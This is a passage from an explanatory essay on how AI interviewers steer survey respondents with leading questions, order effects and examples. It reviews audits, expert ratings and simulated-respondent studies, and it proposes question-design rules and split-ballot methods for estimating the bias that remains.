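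Anthropic's better argument is that people who were excited about emotional support from AI worried more about becoming dependent on it than about not getting that support. The question was about what would stand in the way of their vision, so its wording probably didn't produce the worry about dependence. We still don't know how much the order of the questions mattered. Anthropic could have measured this by asking a random half of the respondents about concerns first.

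Critics have mostly focused on other features of the study. Thorpe reports in *We need to build a qualitative renaissance* that Anthropic's announcement of "qualitative" interviews with 81,000 people caused controversy. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) object in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* that the AI interviewer follows fixed instructions, whereas a human interviewer notices tone and demeanour and responds to what happens in the conversation. They add that a model has no life history that places it in relation to the respondent, and can't reflect on how its own assumptions affect the conversation. They also point out that Anthropic didn't say what prompts or hypotheses it had given the model for writing follow-up questions.

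The missing prompts are the most serious of these problems for anyone trying to detect steering. Published transcripts show what the interviewer asked, but outsiders can't tell whether a line of questioning came from the respondent's answer or from a hypothesis in the instructions. The complaint about fixed instructions is less convincing here. A human interviewer who improvises is also responding to the last answer, which is how the opening of an interview comes to dominate the rest. The effect is harder to measure with human interviewers because each one improvises differently.

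Cotter and colleagues also say that interviewing doesn't simply extract "ready-made insights" from people. If they are right, it may be a mistake to look for an answer that the questions haven't influenced.

### Is there an answer to recover?

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave the best-known reason for doubt. They offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. A pair might be a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90. Many people who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

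This is probably because naming a price makes people think about the prizes, while choosing makes them think about the odds. It is hard to say which gamble such a person really prefers. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they do so depends on the question. They expect this most when the choice is unfamiliar or sets one good thing against another, as questions about what an AI should value usually do.

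On this view, researchers can still measure steering by comparing two wordings, but there is no neutral wording that gives the true answer. Austin and colleagues say AI interviewing in general raises the same difficulty, because it leaves researchers with no clear way to decide whether someone's "true" attitude is their quick answer to a closed question or the answer they give after an interview.

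Other researchers think that people do have stable values that poor questions hide. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague survey questions caused much of the apparent instability in people's political opinions. When he corrected for this measurement error, the opinions looked far steadier. The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover the preferences they already have through practice and feedback, so the strange answers in first-time experiments should fade.

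In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler summed up the disagreement with two comparisons. Values might be like body temperature, which exists before anyone measures it, even if the thermometer is poor. Or they might be like balls and strikes to the baseball umpire who says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," and exist only once someone measures them.

The two views predict different results if researchers interview the same people twice, some months apart, with either the same opening or a different one. Suppose an answer has three parts:

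answer = v + u + e

Here v is the person's lasting view, u is what she constructs in response to a particular opening, and e is noise that differs each time. Let V, U and E be how much each part varies between people. If the parts are unrelated, and if people construct much the same thing whenever they hear the same opening, the correlation between the two interviews is

- (V + U) / (V + U + E) with the same opening
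- V / (V + U + E) with different openings

With invented numbers that add up to 1:

| | V | U | E | Same opening | Different openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly lasting views | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Mostly constructed | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Changing the interview's opening can distinguish the two cases, but repeating the same interview can't, because both give 0.70. The test also shows how both sides could be partly right about the same data. An opening that moves everyone up by half a step changes the average, which is steering, but leaves the correlations unchanged, because people keep their positions relative to one another.

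Memory complicates the test because people may simply repeat their earlier answers. Ariely and colleagues found that people stay consistent with a first answer even when an arbitrary number has influenced it. The participant who posted his interview wrote three months later that he still wanted to be the conductor and was surprised by how little his thinking had changed. He may well have held that view for years, but he had also just reread a transcript in which the interviewer kept returning to it.

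Predicting behaviour is a tougher test than repetition. Wuttke and colleagues cite work by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland in which data from language-model interviews predicted what people did six months later. This suggests that the interviews captured something lasting, which favours the stable-values view. The result isn't conclusive, because a preference first formed during an interview could also last six months and guide behaviour.

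The answer probably differs by kind of question. The nurse would care about her family and her patients' safety however the interview began, and an interviewer who took the time could get her to mention both. But she may never have decided which matters more for the future of AI, and the opening of the interview settled that ranking for her. Anthropic's count of each respondent's main wish depends on such rankings.

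## Measuring how often language-model interviewers steer

Researchers can rarely interview the same people twice with different openings, but they can count how many questions in their existing transcripts look leading. Some do this by hand, and others use a second language model as a judge. Both methods cost far less than an experiment.

### The cleanness rating

Cairns-Lee and colleagues classify everything an interviewer says with a scheme called the cleanness rating. A "clean" question is one that leaves the content of the answer to the respondent. Suppose someone has just said, "AI takes the fun out of my job." The interviewer's next line could fall into any of six categories:

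| Category | What the interviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classically clean | Asks a standard question built on the respondent's own words | "What kind of fun is that?" |
| Clean repeat | Repeats her words accurately without asking anything | "AI takes the fun out of your job." |
| Contextually clean | Introduces the research topic or follows the logic of her answer, adding as little as possible | "How does AI come into your job?" |
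| Mildly leading | Suggests an answer, but her reply shows no sign of following it | "Does that make you want to quit?", when she replies that it's only a job |
| Strongly leading | Strongly suggests an answer, and her reply follows it | "That must make you want to quit", when she replies that she supposes it does |
| Other | Encourages her to go on, or explains the procedure | "Mm-hmm" |

Whether a question counts as mildly or strongly leading depends partly on the reply. This helps in deciding which answers to trust, but the same question can be rated differently in two interviews, and the rater has to guess why someone agreed. In the textbook interview about anger, the interviewer asks a woman who is angry with her grandmother, "Do you cool off by telling yourself that?", and she says yes. Cairns-Lee and colleagues rate the question as strongly leading. "Cool off" is the interviewer's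 metaphor, and the woman had just said that she knows how to keep her mouth shut, so she may have been going along with it, but she may also have said yes because it was true.

Raters agree fairly well. *Clean Language Interviewing as a second-person method in the Science of Consciousness* (Nehyba and Lawley, 2020) compared several raters' scores for 19 interviews and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that one rater's scores don't help predict another's.

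Human interviewers who specialise in clean questions provide a benchmark. Experienced ones can keep close to 90% of their questions clean and fewer than 2% strongly leading, according to JL in *Origin and Development of the Cleanness Rating*, a history by the rating's originator. In one coaching study, the interviewer made about 50 contributions per interview, of which eight were mildly leading and two strongly leading. Followers of the method did much of the rating, and in the largest project a researcher rated 27 of her own 30 interviews. Interviewers without this training presumably lead more often.

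### The SparkMe audit

*SparkMe* applied a version of the rating to language-model interviewers. The researchers recruited 70 workers from seven professions and randomly assigned half to their system, SparkMe, and half to a rival, MimiTalk. Each person talked for up to 45 minutes about AI in the workplace.

A separate language model then judged every question on a scale from 1 (strongly leading) to 5 (classically clean). The researchers considered the definitions of the top three classes too similar to separate, so they merged them, leaving a three-point scale. SparkMe's questions averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk's 2.973. The judge put only five questions in the lowest class, two from SparkMe and three from MimiTalk.

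These averages can be turned into rough percentages. If m is the share of questions in the middle class and s the share in the lowest, then

average = 3 − m − 2s

For SparkMe, m + 2s is 0.042, so the judge rated at most about 4% of its questions as even slightly leading. For MimiTalk, the maximum is about 3%. People rated roughly 10% of trained specialists' questions as leading. The interviews and raters were different, so the comparison is loose, but it seems more likely that the automated judge was lenient than that both systems outperformed the specialists.

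In one of the five flagged questions, the interviewer began by telling a data scientist, "It's great to hear you've had positive experiences with several AI platforms." This praised a favourable answer just before the interviewer asked for another opinion about AI. The interviewer then asked how AI "has impacted the importance of your existing skills", which assumes that AI has had an effect.

The interviewer then offers two options, that AI has "enhanced the value of your current expertise" or that it has "reduced the need for some skills". Neither allows for AI having made no difference, and the positive option covers the person's whole expertise while the negative one covers only some skills. The interviewer ends the message by asking how "that" has influenced the person's approach to work, which assumes an influence and adds another question to the same message.

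Some of this came from the interview guide that the researchers gave the model. The guide includes the perceived impact of AI on existing skills, followed by "enhanced vs. reduced" in brackets, and the model turned that note into a list of answer options. MimiTalk used the same guide, so comparing the two systems can't reveal steering that the guide causes in both.

Some of the other flagged questions are debatable. One asks how learning to write prompts "has changed the way you work with AI", but the researchers describe it as largely open-ended with mild guidance, which would mean it was misclassified. A MimiTalk question asks why the person feels that none of their tasks are suitable for automation. This is leading if the interviewer introduced the idea, but close to a neutral restatement if the person had just said so.

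### What human experts noticed

The researchers also asked five experts in qualitative or human-centred research to read 20 of the transcripts, ten from each system, without telling them which system produced each one. Two experts rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on how well the interviewer avoided imposing its own assumptions and framing, which the researchers call preserving the participant's authorship. A score of 3 meant occasional mildly leading wording, and 4 meant only rare borderline wording. SparkMe averaged 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20.

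The difference was not statistically significant, but ten pairs of transcripts are too few to rule out a real difference. The 95% interval runs from SparkMe being 1.05 points worse to 0.10 points better. The experts' written comments were consistent with the averages. They described MimiTalk's questions as generally shorter and more neutral, and SparkMe's as sometimes verbose, multi-part or highly framed.

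The experts preferred SparkMe in other respects. It scored 4.00 against 2.95 for responding to what people said, and 3.85 against 2.70 for probing. Its strengths and faults may both come from building questions on earlier answers, which requires the interviewer to choose what to mention and how to word it.

The experts often disagreed about individual scores. The study measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

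α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.48 for authorship, 0.12 for responsiveness and 0.15 for probing. Many researchers want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The experts agreed more on which system was better, and all five favoured SparkMe for responsiveness.

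Experts who read a whole interview can notice steering that a judge scoring one question at a time will miss, because ten questions that each lean slightly in the same direction may together steer the answers strongly. The nurse ended up talking about either family time or safety, depending on how her interview opened, yet a judge would flag hardly any of the questions she heard.

### Five interviewers and 450 people

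Ivey and colleagues compared five interviewers, including SparkMe and MimiTalk, in their InterviewPlayground study, published in October 2026. Each interviewer questioned 30 people on each of three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI in office work. All five ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so differences between them came from their instructions and software.

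The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked every interviewer message as leading or not. To test it, Ivey and colleagues had three people experienced in qualitative research mark 100 excerpts. The experts agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.68, and the judge agreed with their median verdict at 0.70. The judge's comparison was slightly easier, because the median of three opinions is steadier than any one of them. Still, this is much better evidence for an automated judge than the SparkMe audit.

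The judge and the experts may also miss the same leading questions, since they worked from the same definition. The definition counts a question as leading if it embeds an assumption, but adds that "Open or neutral questions are not leading." Open questions can be leading too, and a judge that took this rule literally would fail to flag "What happened to make you distrust AI?", which assumes that the respondent distrusts AI.

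Ivey and colleagues count leading messages per interview, not as a share of all messages. An interviewer that asks 3 leading questions out of 20 therefore looks better than one that asks 4 out of 80, although its rate is three times as high. The paper plots the average for each study but has no table of counts for each interviewer, so readers can't tell from it how often any of the five interviewers asks leading questions.

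### Checks for other mistakes

Some researchers check for many kinds of interviewer error at once. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) studied interviews about what people want from software, such as apps for finding a flat or a hiking trail. They collected 14 interviewer mistakes from earlier research, including jargon, vagueness, overlong questions and failing to follow up on a contradiction, but the list does not include asking leading questions.

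GPT-4o and a human analyst each checked 30 questions for all 14 mistakes, and they agreed on 81% of the 420 decisions. That sounds better than it is. The analyst found a mistake in 42% of the decisions and GPT-4o in 39%, so they would have agreed 52% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, comes to

(0.81 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.6

Raw agreement is even more misleading for rare mistakes. The analyst thought five of the 30 questions didn't suit the person being interviewed. GPT-4o flagged none of them, yet the two agreed on 83% of the questions. If 4% of an interviewer's questions are leading, a judge that never flags anything will be correct on 96% of the questions.

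Shen and colleagues also had GPT-4o and the analyst write questions that avoided a given mistake. In 68% of 128 comparisons, people thought GPT-4o's question avoided it better. But several of the mistakes involve not asking enough, such as failing to bring out the person's unstated assumptions. An interviewer can easily avoid that mistake by suggesting an assumption itself, which the list doesn't count as a mistake.

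Wuttke and colleagues had two research assistants look for violations of the interviewers' instructions in every turn of the five interviews conducted by GPT-4 and the six conducted by students. GPT-4 averaged 72 violations per interview and the students averaged 64. The GPT-4 interviews were longer, at 22 minutes compared with 16, so GPT-4 committed about 3.3 violations a minute and the students about 4.

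The student interviewers suggested answers more often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 accounted for 67% of the violations of the rule against judging answers, typically with praise such as "Your definition of politics is quite insightful." It also accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on surprising or unclear answers.

Another rule told interviewers to restate answers to check their understanding, and the students committed 94% of the violations of it. Breaking this rule may have reduced steering, since restating an answer lets the interviewer replace the respondent's words with its own. The total number of violations is therefore a poor measure of steering, though some individual categories are informative.

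### From suspect wording to changed answers

These audits count wording that looks likely to steer people, but they don't show whether anyone's answer changed. A leading question does no harm when it suggests the answer the person would have given anyway. In the invented survey about privacy, an audit would flag all 300 requests to confirm, but only 96 of them produced a wrong answer.

Audits can also miss strong effects. Swapping the order of Hyman and Sheatsley's two questions about reporters doubled support for admitting Communist reporters. The wording stayed the same, so a judge reading one question at a time would have given both orders the same scores.

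Finding out whether flagged questions change answers requires a split-ballot experiment. Randomly assigning people to either an ordinary interviewer or one whose leading questions have been removed would need a very large sample if most people never hear the leading question being tested. Suppose the question comes up in 10% of interviews and changes the answer of 20% of the people who hear it. The overall result moves by 2 percentage points, and measuring that to within 1 point requires about 19,000 people in each group.

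A study would need fewer interviews if it randomised when the question comes up. Whenever a judge flagged a question the interviewer was about to ask, the software would randomly send either that question or a neutral version. The researchers would compare only the people who reached such a moment, among whom the shift is 20 points. About 200 people per group would measure it to within 10 points, which is the same precision relative to the size of the effect. Finding those 400 people would take 4,000 interviews instead of 38,000.

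This design would test only the questions the judge flags, so researchers would also have to randomise some it passes. No published study of language-model interviewers appears to have linked an audit to answers in this way.

### Trying out questions on simulated respondents

Pretesting means trying out questions before a study begins. Simulated respondents make this quick and cheap, but they are useful for measuring steering only if they react to wording as people do.

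In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2024), Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether language models react to question wording as people do. They gave nine models pairs of survey questions that differed in ways known to change people's answers, such as the order of the options. The models generally did not react as people do, especially those that developers had trained further on human feedback. Models that did shift in the same direction as people also reacted to changes that don't significantly affect people's answers, such as typing errors. Pretesting questions on these models could therefore flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. Those models are now old, but simulated respondents in tests from 2026 still reacted to anchors and menus differently from people.

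Instructions can also make simulated respondents too compliant. Before its human study, *SparkMe* tested its interviewer on 200 simulated workers that were prompted to always answer the question asked and never skip one. This left them little room to object to a question's assumptions, so we can't tell from their cooperation whether a person would object.

Ivey and colleagues built more elaborate simulated respondents. Each has a short description, 200 written memories, and a low, medium or high level of six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to share private matters. When the interviewer asks a question, the software retrieves the five memories that seem most relevant, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model writes the reply. Experts who read excerpts without knowing which were real rated the simulated respondents 3.51 out of 4 for realism and the human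 ones 3.34, a difference that wasn't significant.

The same five interviewers questioned these simulated respondents on the same three topics. Across the 15 combinations of interviewer and topic, the average number of leading questions in the simulated interviews correlated at 0.98 with the average in the human interviews (95% interval 0.93 to 0.99). An interviewer that asks many leading questions in simulation will probably ask many in a real study.

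Two sets of numbers can correlate highly even when their values differ. If three interviewers averaged 1, 2 and 4 leading questions with people and 2, 4 and 8 in simulation, the correlation would be 1. Some of the agreement on leading questions may come from interview length alone, because longer interviews contain more questions of every kind and the average number of turns had a correlation of 0.94 between the two settings.

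Ivey and colleagues repeated the simulations with six other models as the respondents. With the smallest, at 0.8 billion parameters, the correlation for leading questions was still 0.93, although the correlation for how much relevant material respondents provided fell to 0.09. How often an interviewer asks leading questions apparently depends little on who is answering, so researchers can use even a crude simulated respondent to check for them before a study.

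But the simulation can't show how often real people give in to those habits, because its designers partly decided that in advance. Under their instructions, when a question presupposes a detail, a respondent with a poor memory "often accepts it rather than checking". A highly knowledgeable respondent "Will correct a question's false premise when it doesn't fit reality." Ivey and colleagues set the mix of these respondents to match how the human participants had rated their own memory and knowledge. If a pretest found that 30% of the simulated respondents accepted a false assumption, that figure would partly reflect those ratings and the wording of the instructions.

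## Designing questions that steer less

No wording is perfectly neutral, but an interviewer can hold back its suggestions until respondents have answered in their own words. Seven rules follow from the experiments on examples, numbers, lists, sentence frames and leading questions. Most come from survey practice, and there is little evidence on how well they work for language-model interviewers.

| Rule | Evidence from surveys and laboratories | Evidence from language-model interviewers |
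|---|---|---|
| Ask openly before offering anything | Strong | One experiment varied the order, which changed answers on one of two issues |
| Give no example, or several unlike ones in random order | Mixed, since examples also remind people | None |
| Ask for a number before showing a range | Strong | None |
| Build lists from earlier open answers, shuffle them and keep a real "other" | Strong, except that "other" rarely works | A working system, but no test of steering |
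| Offer sentence frames only as a second step | None | None |
| Ask what a summary gets wrong, not whether it is right | Indirect, from research on acquiescence | One experiment showed the danger of "Is that correct?" but didn't try the alternative |
| Let people revise at the end | Little | Some interviewers do this, but nobody seems to have tested it |

### The reasons and the costs

An interviewer can record both an open and a closed answer by asking the open question and then showing a list of options. The open question has to come first because the list can't change an answer already given. Answering both takes more effort, and *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) notes that respondents who feel overwhelmed by questions may drop out or rush. Answering the open question can also change the closed answer that follows, so researchers shouldn't treat the second answer as independent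 of the first.

An interviewer should give examples only to respondents who ask what a question means or clearly misunderstand it. It can then offer three dissimilar examples, drawn at random from a longer list that the researchers wrote in advance, so that each example appears in only a few interviews. Researchers can also measure how much an example steers answers by comparing respondents who saw it with those who saw other examples. But respondents who saw examples have answered a different question from everyone else, so the software should record which examples each of them saw.

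A question about an amount should not include a figure, as in "What is the highest chance of nausea you would accept?" If the respondent doesn't know how to answer, the interviewer can explain that any number from 0% to 100% is possible. This doesn't favor any part of the scale, though some people will probably choose a number near the middle. Answers given without a range are noisier, and some will be in the wrong unit, but the interviewer can clarify the unit without suggesting a figure.

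Lists are still useful for counting answers, and the best source of options is what earlier respondents said. Geiecke and Jaravel asked 466 Americans what made their lives meaningful, and pets, which few researchers would have thought to list, came up about as often as religion and spirituality.

*Dynamic Surveys* (Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that builds the list of answer options during the survey. Each respondent first answers an open question. While she types her reply to a follow-up, GPT-4o sorts her first answer into themes drawn from earlier respondents' answers, adding a new theme if none fits. She then rates and ranks the themes. Respondents can therefore give an answer that isn't already on the list, because they write their own before seeing anyone else's and the list grows to include it.

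Lei and colleagues tried the platform with 93 students and asked 44 of them about the experience, but this doesn't show whether the themes steered the students' ratings. The first respondents also see a shorter list of themes than the last. Researchers can avoid this by building the list in a pilot study and then keeping its contents fixed. They can also shuffle the order for each respondent. They should check the model's names for the themes, since "outdated courses" and "courses to update" could get different ratings.

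Sentence frames can help people who have something to say but can't get started. The interviewer should offer one only after the respondent has tried a direct question, and the software should store the two answers separately. However, people who struggle with the direct question may have the least settled views, and so be the most likely to accept whatever the frame presupposes.

In Barari and colleagues' experiment, the option of an easy "yes" led respondents to accept most of the wrong categories. Asking what a summary gets wrong removes that option, but it presupposes a mistake, and an obliging respondent may invent one. "What, if anything, would you change?" is a reasonable compromise, though it takes longer to answer than a yes/no question, and some people will still reply "nothing" without reading the summary.

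People often remember something important late. Geiecke and Jaravel's interviewer therefore asks near the end whether there is anything else to discuss, and then has the respondent rate how well the interview describes her views. An interviewer could also let her edit her main answers. The interview may have changed her mind by then, so the revised answer isn't necessarily better, and researchers should keep both. If many people revise the same answer in the same direction, something in the interview between the original answer and the revision probably influenced them.

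### Instructing the model to be non-directive

The simplest way to build such rules into a system is to write them into the prompt, as Geiecke and Jaravel did with their single-model interviewer. They told the model not to suggest answers, to let respondents raise topics themselves, to ask about specific events instead of generalities, and to avoid questions that "assume a particular view". A researcher can study a new subject by changing only the outline and the fixed opening question.

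Eight doctoral students in sociology graded transcripts of four kinds of interview on a scale where 3 was what an average human expert could have achieved in a 30-minute text chat and 5 was what the best expert could have. The language model averaged 3.2 by text and 3.9 by voice. The human interviewers, who were doctoral students or recent graduates, averaged 2.8 by text and 3.6 face to face. Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so the difference between the model and the humans in text chat could easily be due to chance. In the study about meaning in life, respondents wrote 142% more words than people who answered in ordinary text boxes.

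These are good results for such a simple system, but they measure the general quality of an interview, and a pleasant, well-paced interview can still steer the respondent's answers. Even this careful prompt contains small assumptions. One of its sample probes, "Why is this important to you?", assumes that the topic is important to the respondent, who may have only mentioned it in passing. The fixed opening of the climate interviews asks how concerned the respondent is about climate change, which may be a strange question for someone who isn't concerned at all.

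Another instruction tells the interviewer to try a question again from a different angle if the respondent can't answer it. Doing this once is sensible, but some models overdo it. Ivey and colleagues found that repetitive questioning was the most common failing in the interviews that people had rated worst. One participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question." Repetition can also steer respondents, because it suggests that their first answer was wrong.

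A prompt that works with one model may fail with the next. Wuttke and colleagues had already tested their prompts on GPT-4o when OpenAI released GPT-5, shortly before their German study was due to start. In trials, GPT-5 lost focus and asked far too many probing questions, so they went back to GPT-4o.

The instruction "Be non-directive" also leaves a lot to the model's judgement. A narrower instruction, such as "Use only ideas that the respondent or the interview guide has already mentioned," might be easier to follow, though nobody seems to have compared the two. With the narrower instruction, the guide would have to be neutral too, since a model can turn a researcher's notes into answer options, as happened with "enhanced vs. reduced" in the *SparkMe* study.

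### Letting the model write only the probes

Guven and colleagues gave their model much less freedom. Their guide, on how students seek help with their studies, had two sections, each with a yes/no screening question and six open main questions. The model wrote the probes and sometimes rephrased a main question to fit earlier answers. Guven and colleagues argue that this keeps the interview based on questions the researchers can justify. Because the main questions are written in advance, the researchers' colleagues can also read them and remove leading ones before anyone answers them.

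The platform by Gårdhus and colleagues can go further and ask the main questions word for word. It also checks whether the respondent is refusing to answer and whether she has been asked enough follow-up questions. To keep a fixed question from sounding abrupt, the system can add a transition such as "Let's talk more about your use of AI at work". *Disclose with Care* (2026) describes a stricter version for another interview chatbot, in which one component writes a short phrase before and after a question but may not change the question or ask its own.

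Fixing the main questions can still leave much of the interview to the model. Guven and colleagues' guide had 14 fixed questions, but respondents in the model-led interviews answered an average of 31, so the model must have written more than half of them. Seven of the 20 model-led interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions. Five of these 20 respondents skipped questions, 22 times in total, while none of the 21 people interviewed by a human skipped any.

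The researchers suggest that the later probes may have felt repetitive, or that people find it easier to turn down a machine. If the second explanation is right, people might also find it easier to reject a machine's assumptions. But respondents in Barari and colleagues' experiment accepted many of the wrong categories, which is a reason to doubt that.

Freedom to adapt has benefits, though, because an interviewer can follow up on what a person says in a way that a fixed question can't. In Ivey and colleagues' comparison, the interviewer that drew out the most relevant material covered every subtopic in the guide and probed answers that lacked detail. When one person mentioned that older and younger Asian Americans differed politically, this interviewer asked for examples of politicians or policies that the two groups saw differently.

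No published study seems to have compared how many leading questions a free interviewer asks with how many are asked by one that writes only the probes, using the same topic and model. Until someone does, the choice depends mostly on the purpose. A survey that reports percentages needs fixed main questions, because it makes little sense to add up answers to different questions. A free interviewer is better suited to an early study of what the survey should ask about.

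### Checking each question before sending it

Generated probes can still be leading under either design, so a third safeguard is to check each one before the respondent sees it. The check could work like this:

1. The interviewing model drafts a question.
2. A second model reads the draft and the transcript. It looks for ideas that come from neither the respondent nor the guide, for assumptions, and for judgements of an answer.
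3. If it finds any, it rewrites the question without them and checks the new version.
4. If the new version also fails, the software sends a stock probe such as "Can you tell me more about that?" or moves on to the next main question.
5. The software saves the draft, the verdict and the question it finally sent, so that researchers can review them.

Suppose a respondent says she mostly uses AI for recipes, and the model drafts the reply "That's great! Has it made cooking less stressful?" The draft praises her answer, introduces the topic of stress and assumes that cooking used to be stressful. The second model could replace it with "Can you tell me about the last time you used it for a recipe?"

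Parts of this check already exist. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) describes an interviewer instructed to discard and rewrite any question that is closed or repeats an earlier one. However, it is also told to use "a new conceptual angle or scenario", which encourages the model to bring in its own ideas. The chatbot in *Disclose with Care* can rewrite a message so that it contains exactly one question. This would have helped in Lei and colleagues' survey, where a student called some courses outdated and the interviewer asked, in a single message, which courses those were and what to add to them.

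*MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) instead has a supervising model follow the interview in the background and advise the model that asks the questions. This avoids a delay before each question, but the advice may come too late to stop a leading question.

Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence that rewriting can work. With little guidance, GPT-4o wrote follow-up questions that were about as relevant, clear and informative as those of trained human interviewers. When GPT-4o and a human analyst both had to avoid a specific mistake, people rated GPT-4o's questions higher on all three measures (4.4 against 3.5 out of 5 for relevance). Telling the model which mistake to avoid therefore looks promising, although the mistakes in the study did not include leading questions.

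Shen and colleagues also found that 98% of follow-up questions made sense with no more than four turns of earlier conversation. But checking for leading questions requires the whole transcript, because the respondent may have introduced an idea in the question much earlier.

A check will miss some leading questions and flag some harmless ones. Suppose an interviewer asks 30 questions, three of which are leading. If the check catches 80% of the leading questions and the rewrite repairs three quarters of those, it removes

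3 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.8

leading questions per interview and leaves 1.2. If it also flags 10% of the 27 harmless questions, it needlessly rewrites 2.7 of them, slightly more than the 2.4 leading questions it catches. The rewrite should therefore change as little as possible, or it will replace good, specific probes with bland ones.

The check also takes time. Geiecke and Jaravel report almost no delay with their single model, while an earlier system that used several models typically took six seconds. That is probably fine in a text chat, since Guven and colleagues' human interviewers needed about 39 seconds to read an answer and write the next question. But six seconds is a long silence in a spoken conversation, and some voice respondents in Wuttke and colleagues' study complained about slow replies.

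### How much effort respondents will accept

Most of these safeguards make questions harder to answer. Tired respondents are probably easier to steer, because accepting a suggestion saves them work, so using too many of these safeguards in one interview could increase steering.

Wuttke and colleagues measured some of this burden in their German study. They randomly assigned 1,039 people to an interview by voice, by text chat or in whichever form they preferred. The final analysis included only 571 people. The researchers excluded about a quarter of respondents because they couldn't match the interviews to the survey answers, and many others quit, mainly in the group that had to use voice. People who had a choice overwhelmingly picked text.

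Voice interviews produced a median of 556 words per respondent, compared with 222 in text chat. But only 56% of voice respondents had no trouble giving their answers, compared with 79% in text. Typing was also tiring, and typed answers became shorter after about the tenth turn. Most people felt that the interview captured their views better than the standard questionnaire that followed, but many, especially those who had typed, would still prefer the questionnaire next time.

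Designers can limit the number of probes. Barari and colleagues allowed at most one per question, because earlier research suggested that too many probes make people stop answering. Five main questions with one probe each come to ten questions, which is roughly where typed answers began to get shorter in the German study. The most important question should come early, while people still have the energy to answer it fully.

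Letting people choose between voice and text probably keeps more of them in the study, but it makes the two groups hard to compare. People who choose to speak may differ from those who choose to type, and people tend to favour the last options they hear but the first ones they read. Researchers comparing wordings should therefore randomise them separately within each mode.

### Estimating the bias that remains

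Even carefully designed questions steer answers to some extent, and a split ballot can show how much the answers depend on one feature of the wording. Suppose an employer wants to know how many of its staff value flexibility. It randomly assigns half of them to be asked "What matters to you in a job?" and the other half to be asked the same question with "such as flexibility" added, keeping everything else the same. Someone who doesn't know which wording each person saw then marks whether each answer mentions flexibility.

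If the shares who mention it are p_A and p_B, and n_A and n_B people answered each wording, the estimated effect of the example is p_B − p_A. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is

√( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

Say 200 of 400 people mention flexibility with wording A and 240 of 400 with wording B. The difference is 60% − 50% = 10 points, and the standard error is

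√( 0.25/400 + 0.24/400 ) = 0.035

or 3.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3 to 17 points. The example clearly raises the number of mentions, but the data fit both a small effect and a large one.

The employer should work out beforehand how many people it needs. The usual target is 80% power, which means that a real effect of the expected size would be statistically significant in four out of five such studies. The number needed for each wording is

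n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_B − p_A)²

Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% between two wordings takes about 385 people per wording, or 770 in total. This comes from (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.49 / 0.01, where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives 80% power. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 people per wording, roughly four times as many.

These numbers refer to people who finish. If only 55% of those assigned are included in the analysis, as in the German study, the employer needs to start with about 1,400 people to end up with 770. The employer should also compare dropout between the wordings, because if more people drop out with one wording, the remaining groups may no longer be alike.

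Researchers can test several questions on the same 770 people if the software randomises each question's wording separately. But each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so with five independent tests at the 5% significance level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The report should then give both results, 50% without the example and 60% with it, rather than their 55% average, which isn't the answer to any question people saw. Readers can then see that adding three words moves this result by about 10 points, though not which figure is closer to what people would say on reflection.

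### A values interview, rewritten

Here is a flawed interview in which the same employer asks its staff what they value at work, with a rewrite of each question:

| Original question | How it steers | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you value most in a job, such as flexibility?" | It gives one example and leaves room for only one value | "What, if anything, matters to you in a job?" |
| "Is that because of your family, your health or something else?" | Its two reasons come from the interviewer, and few people will choose "something else" | "What is it about that that matters to you?", with the respondent's own words in place of the first "that" |
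| "How much of your pay would you give up for it, say 5% or 10%?" | It mentions two figures and assumes that the person would give up some pay | "What share of your pay, if any, would you give up for that?" |
| "Please complete this sentence: A good manager protects my ____." | It presupposes that managers should protect something, and a noun fits best | "How would you like a manager to treat you?", with the frame "I work best when my manager ____" only for people who get stuck |
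| "So flexibility matters most to you, is that right?" | It uses the interviewer's word, adds a ranking and invites a yes | "Here are your answers in your own words. What, if anything, would you add, remove or change?" |

If the employer needs percentages, it can first try the rewritten interview on a few dozen people and build a list from their answers. Each later respondent would see this list after the second question, with the items in random order and their own answer included.

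The original questions also build on one another. A man who mostly wants to be left alone to finish what he starts might answer the first question with "Flexibility, I suppose," because he has nothing against it. He might then pick family as the reason, offer 5% of his pay because 10% sounds like a lot, complete the sentence with "time" and agree with the summary. His answers would consistently describe someone who values flexibility for the sake of his family, but the interviewer introduced both ideas.

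In the rewritten interview, he says he likes to finish what he starts and that meetings keep breaking up his mornings. He wouldn't give up any pay to avoid them, because he thinks they waste the company's money too. He would like his manager to ask before booking his time. When he reads his answers at the end, he adds that he would miss his colleagues if he worked alone.
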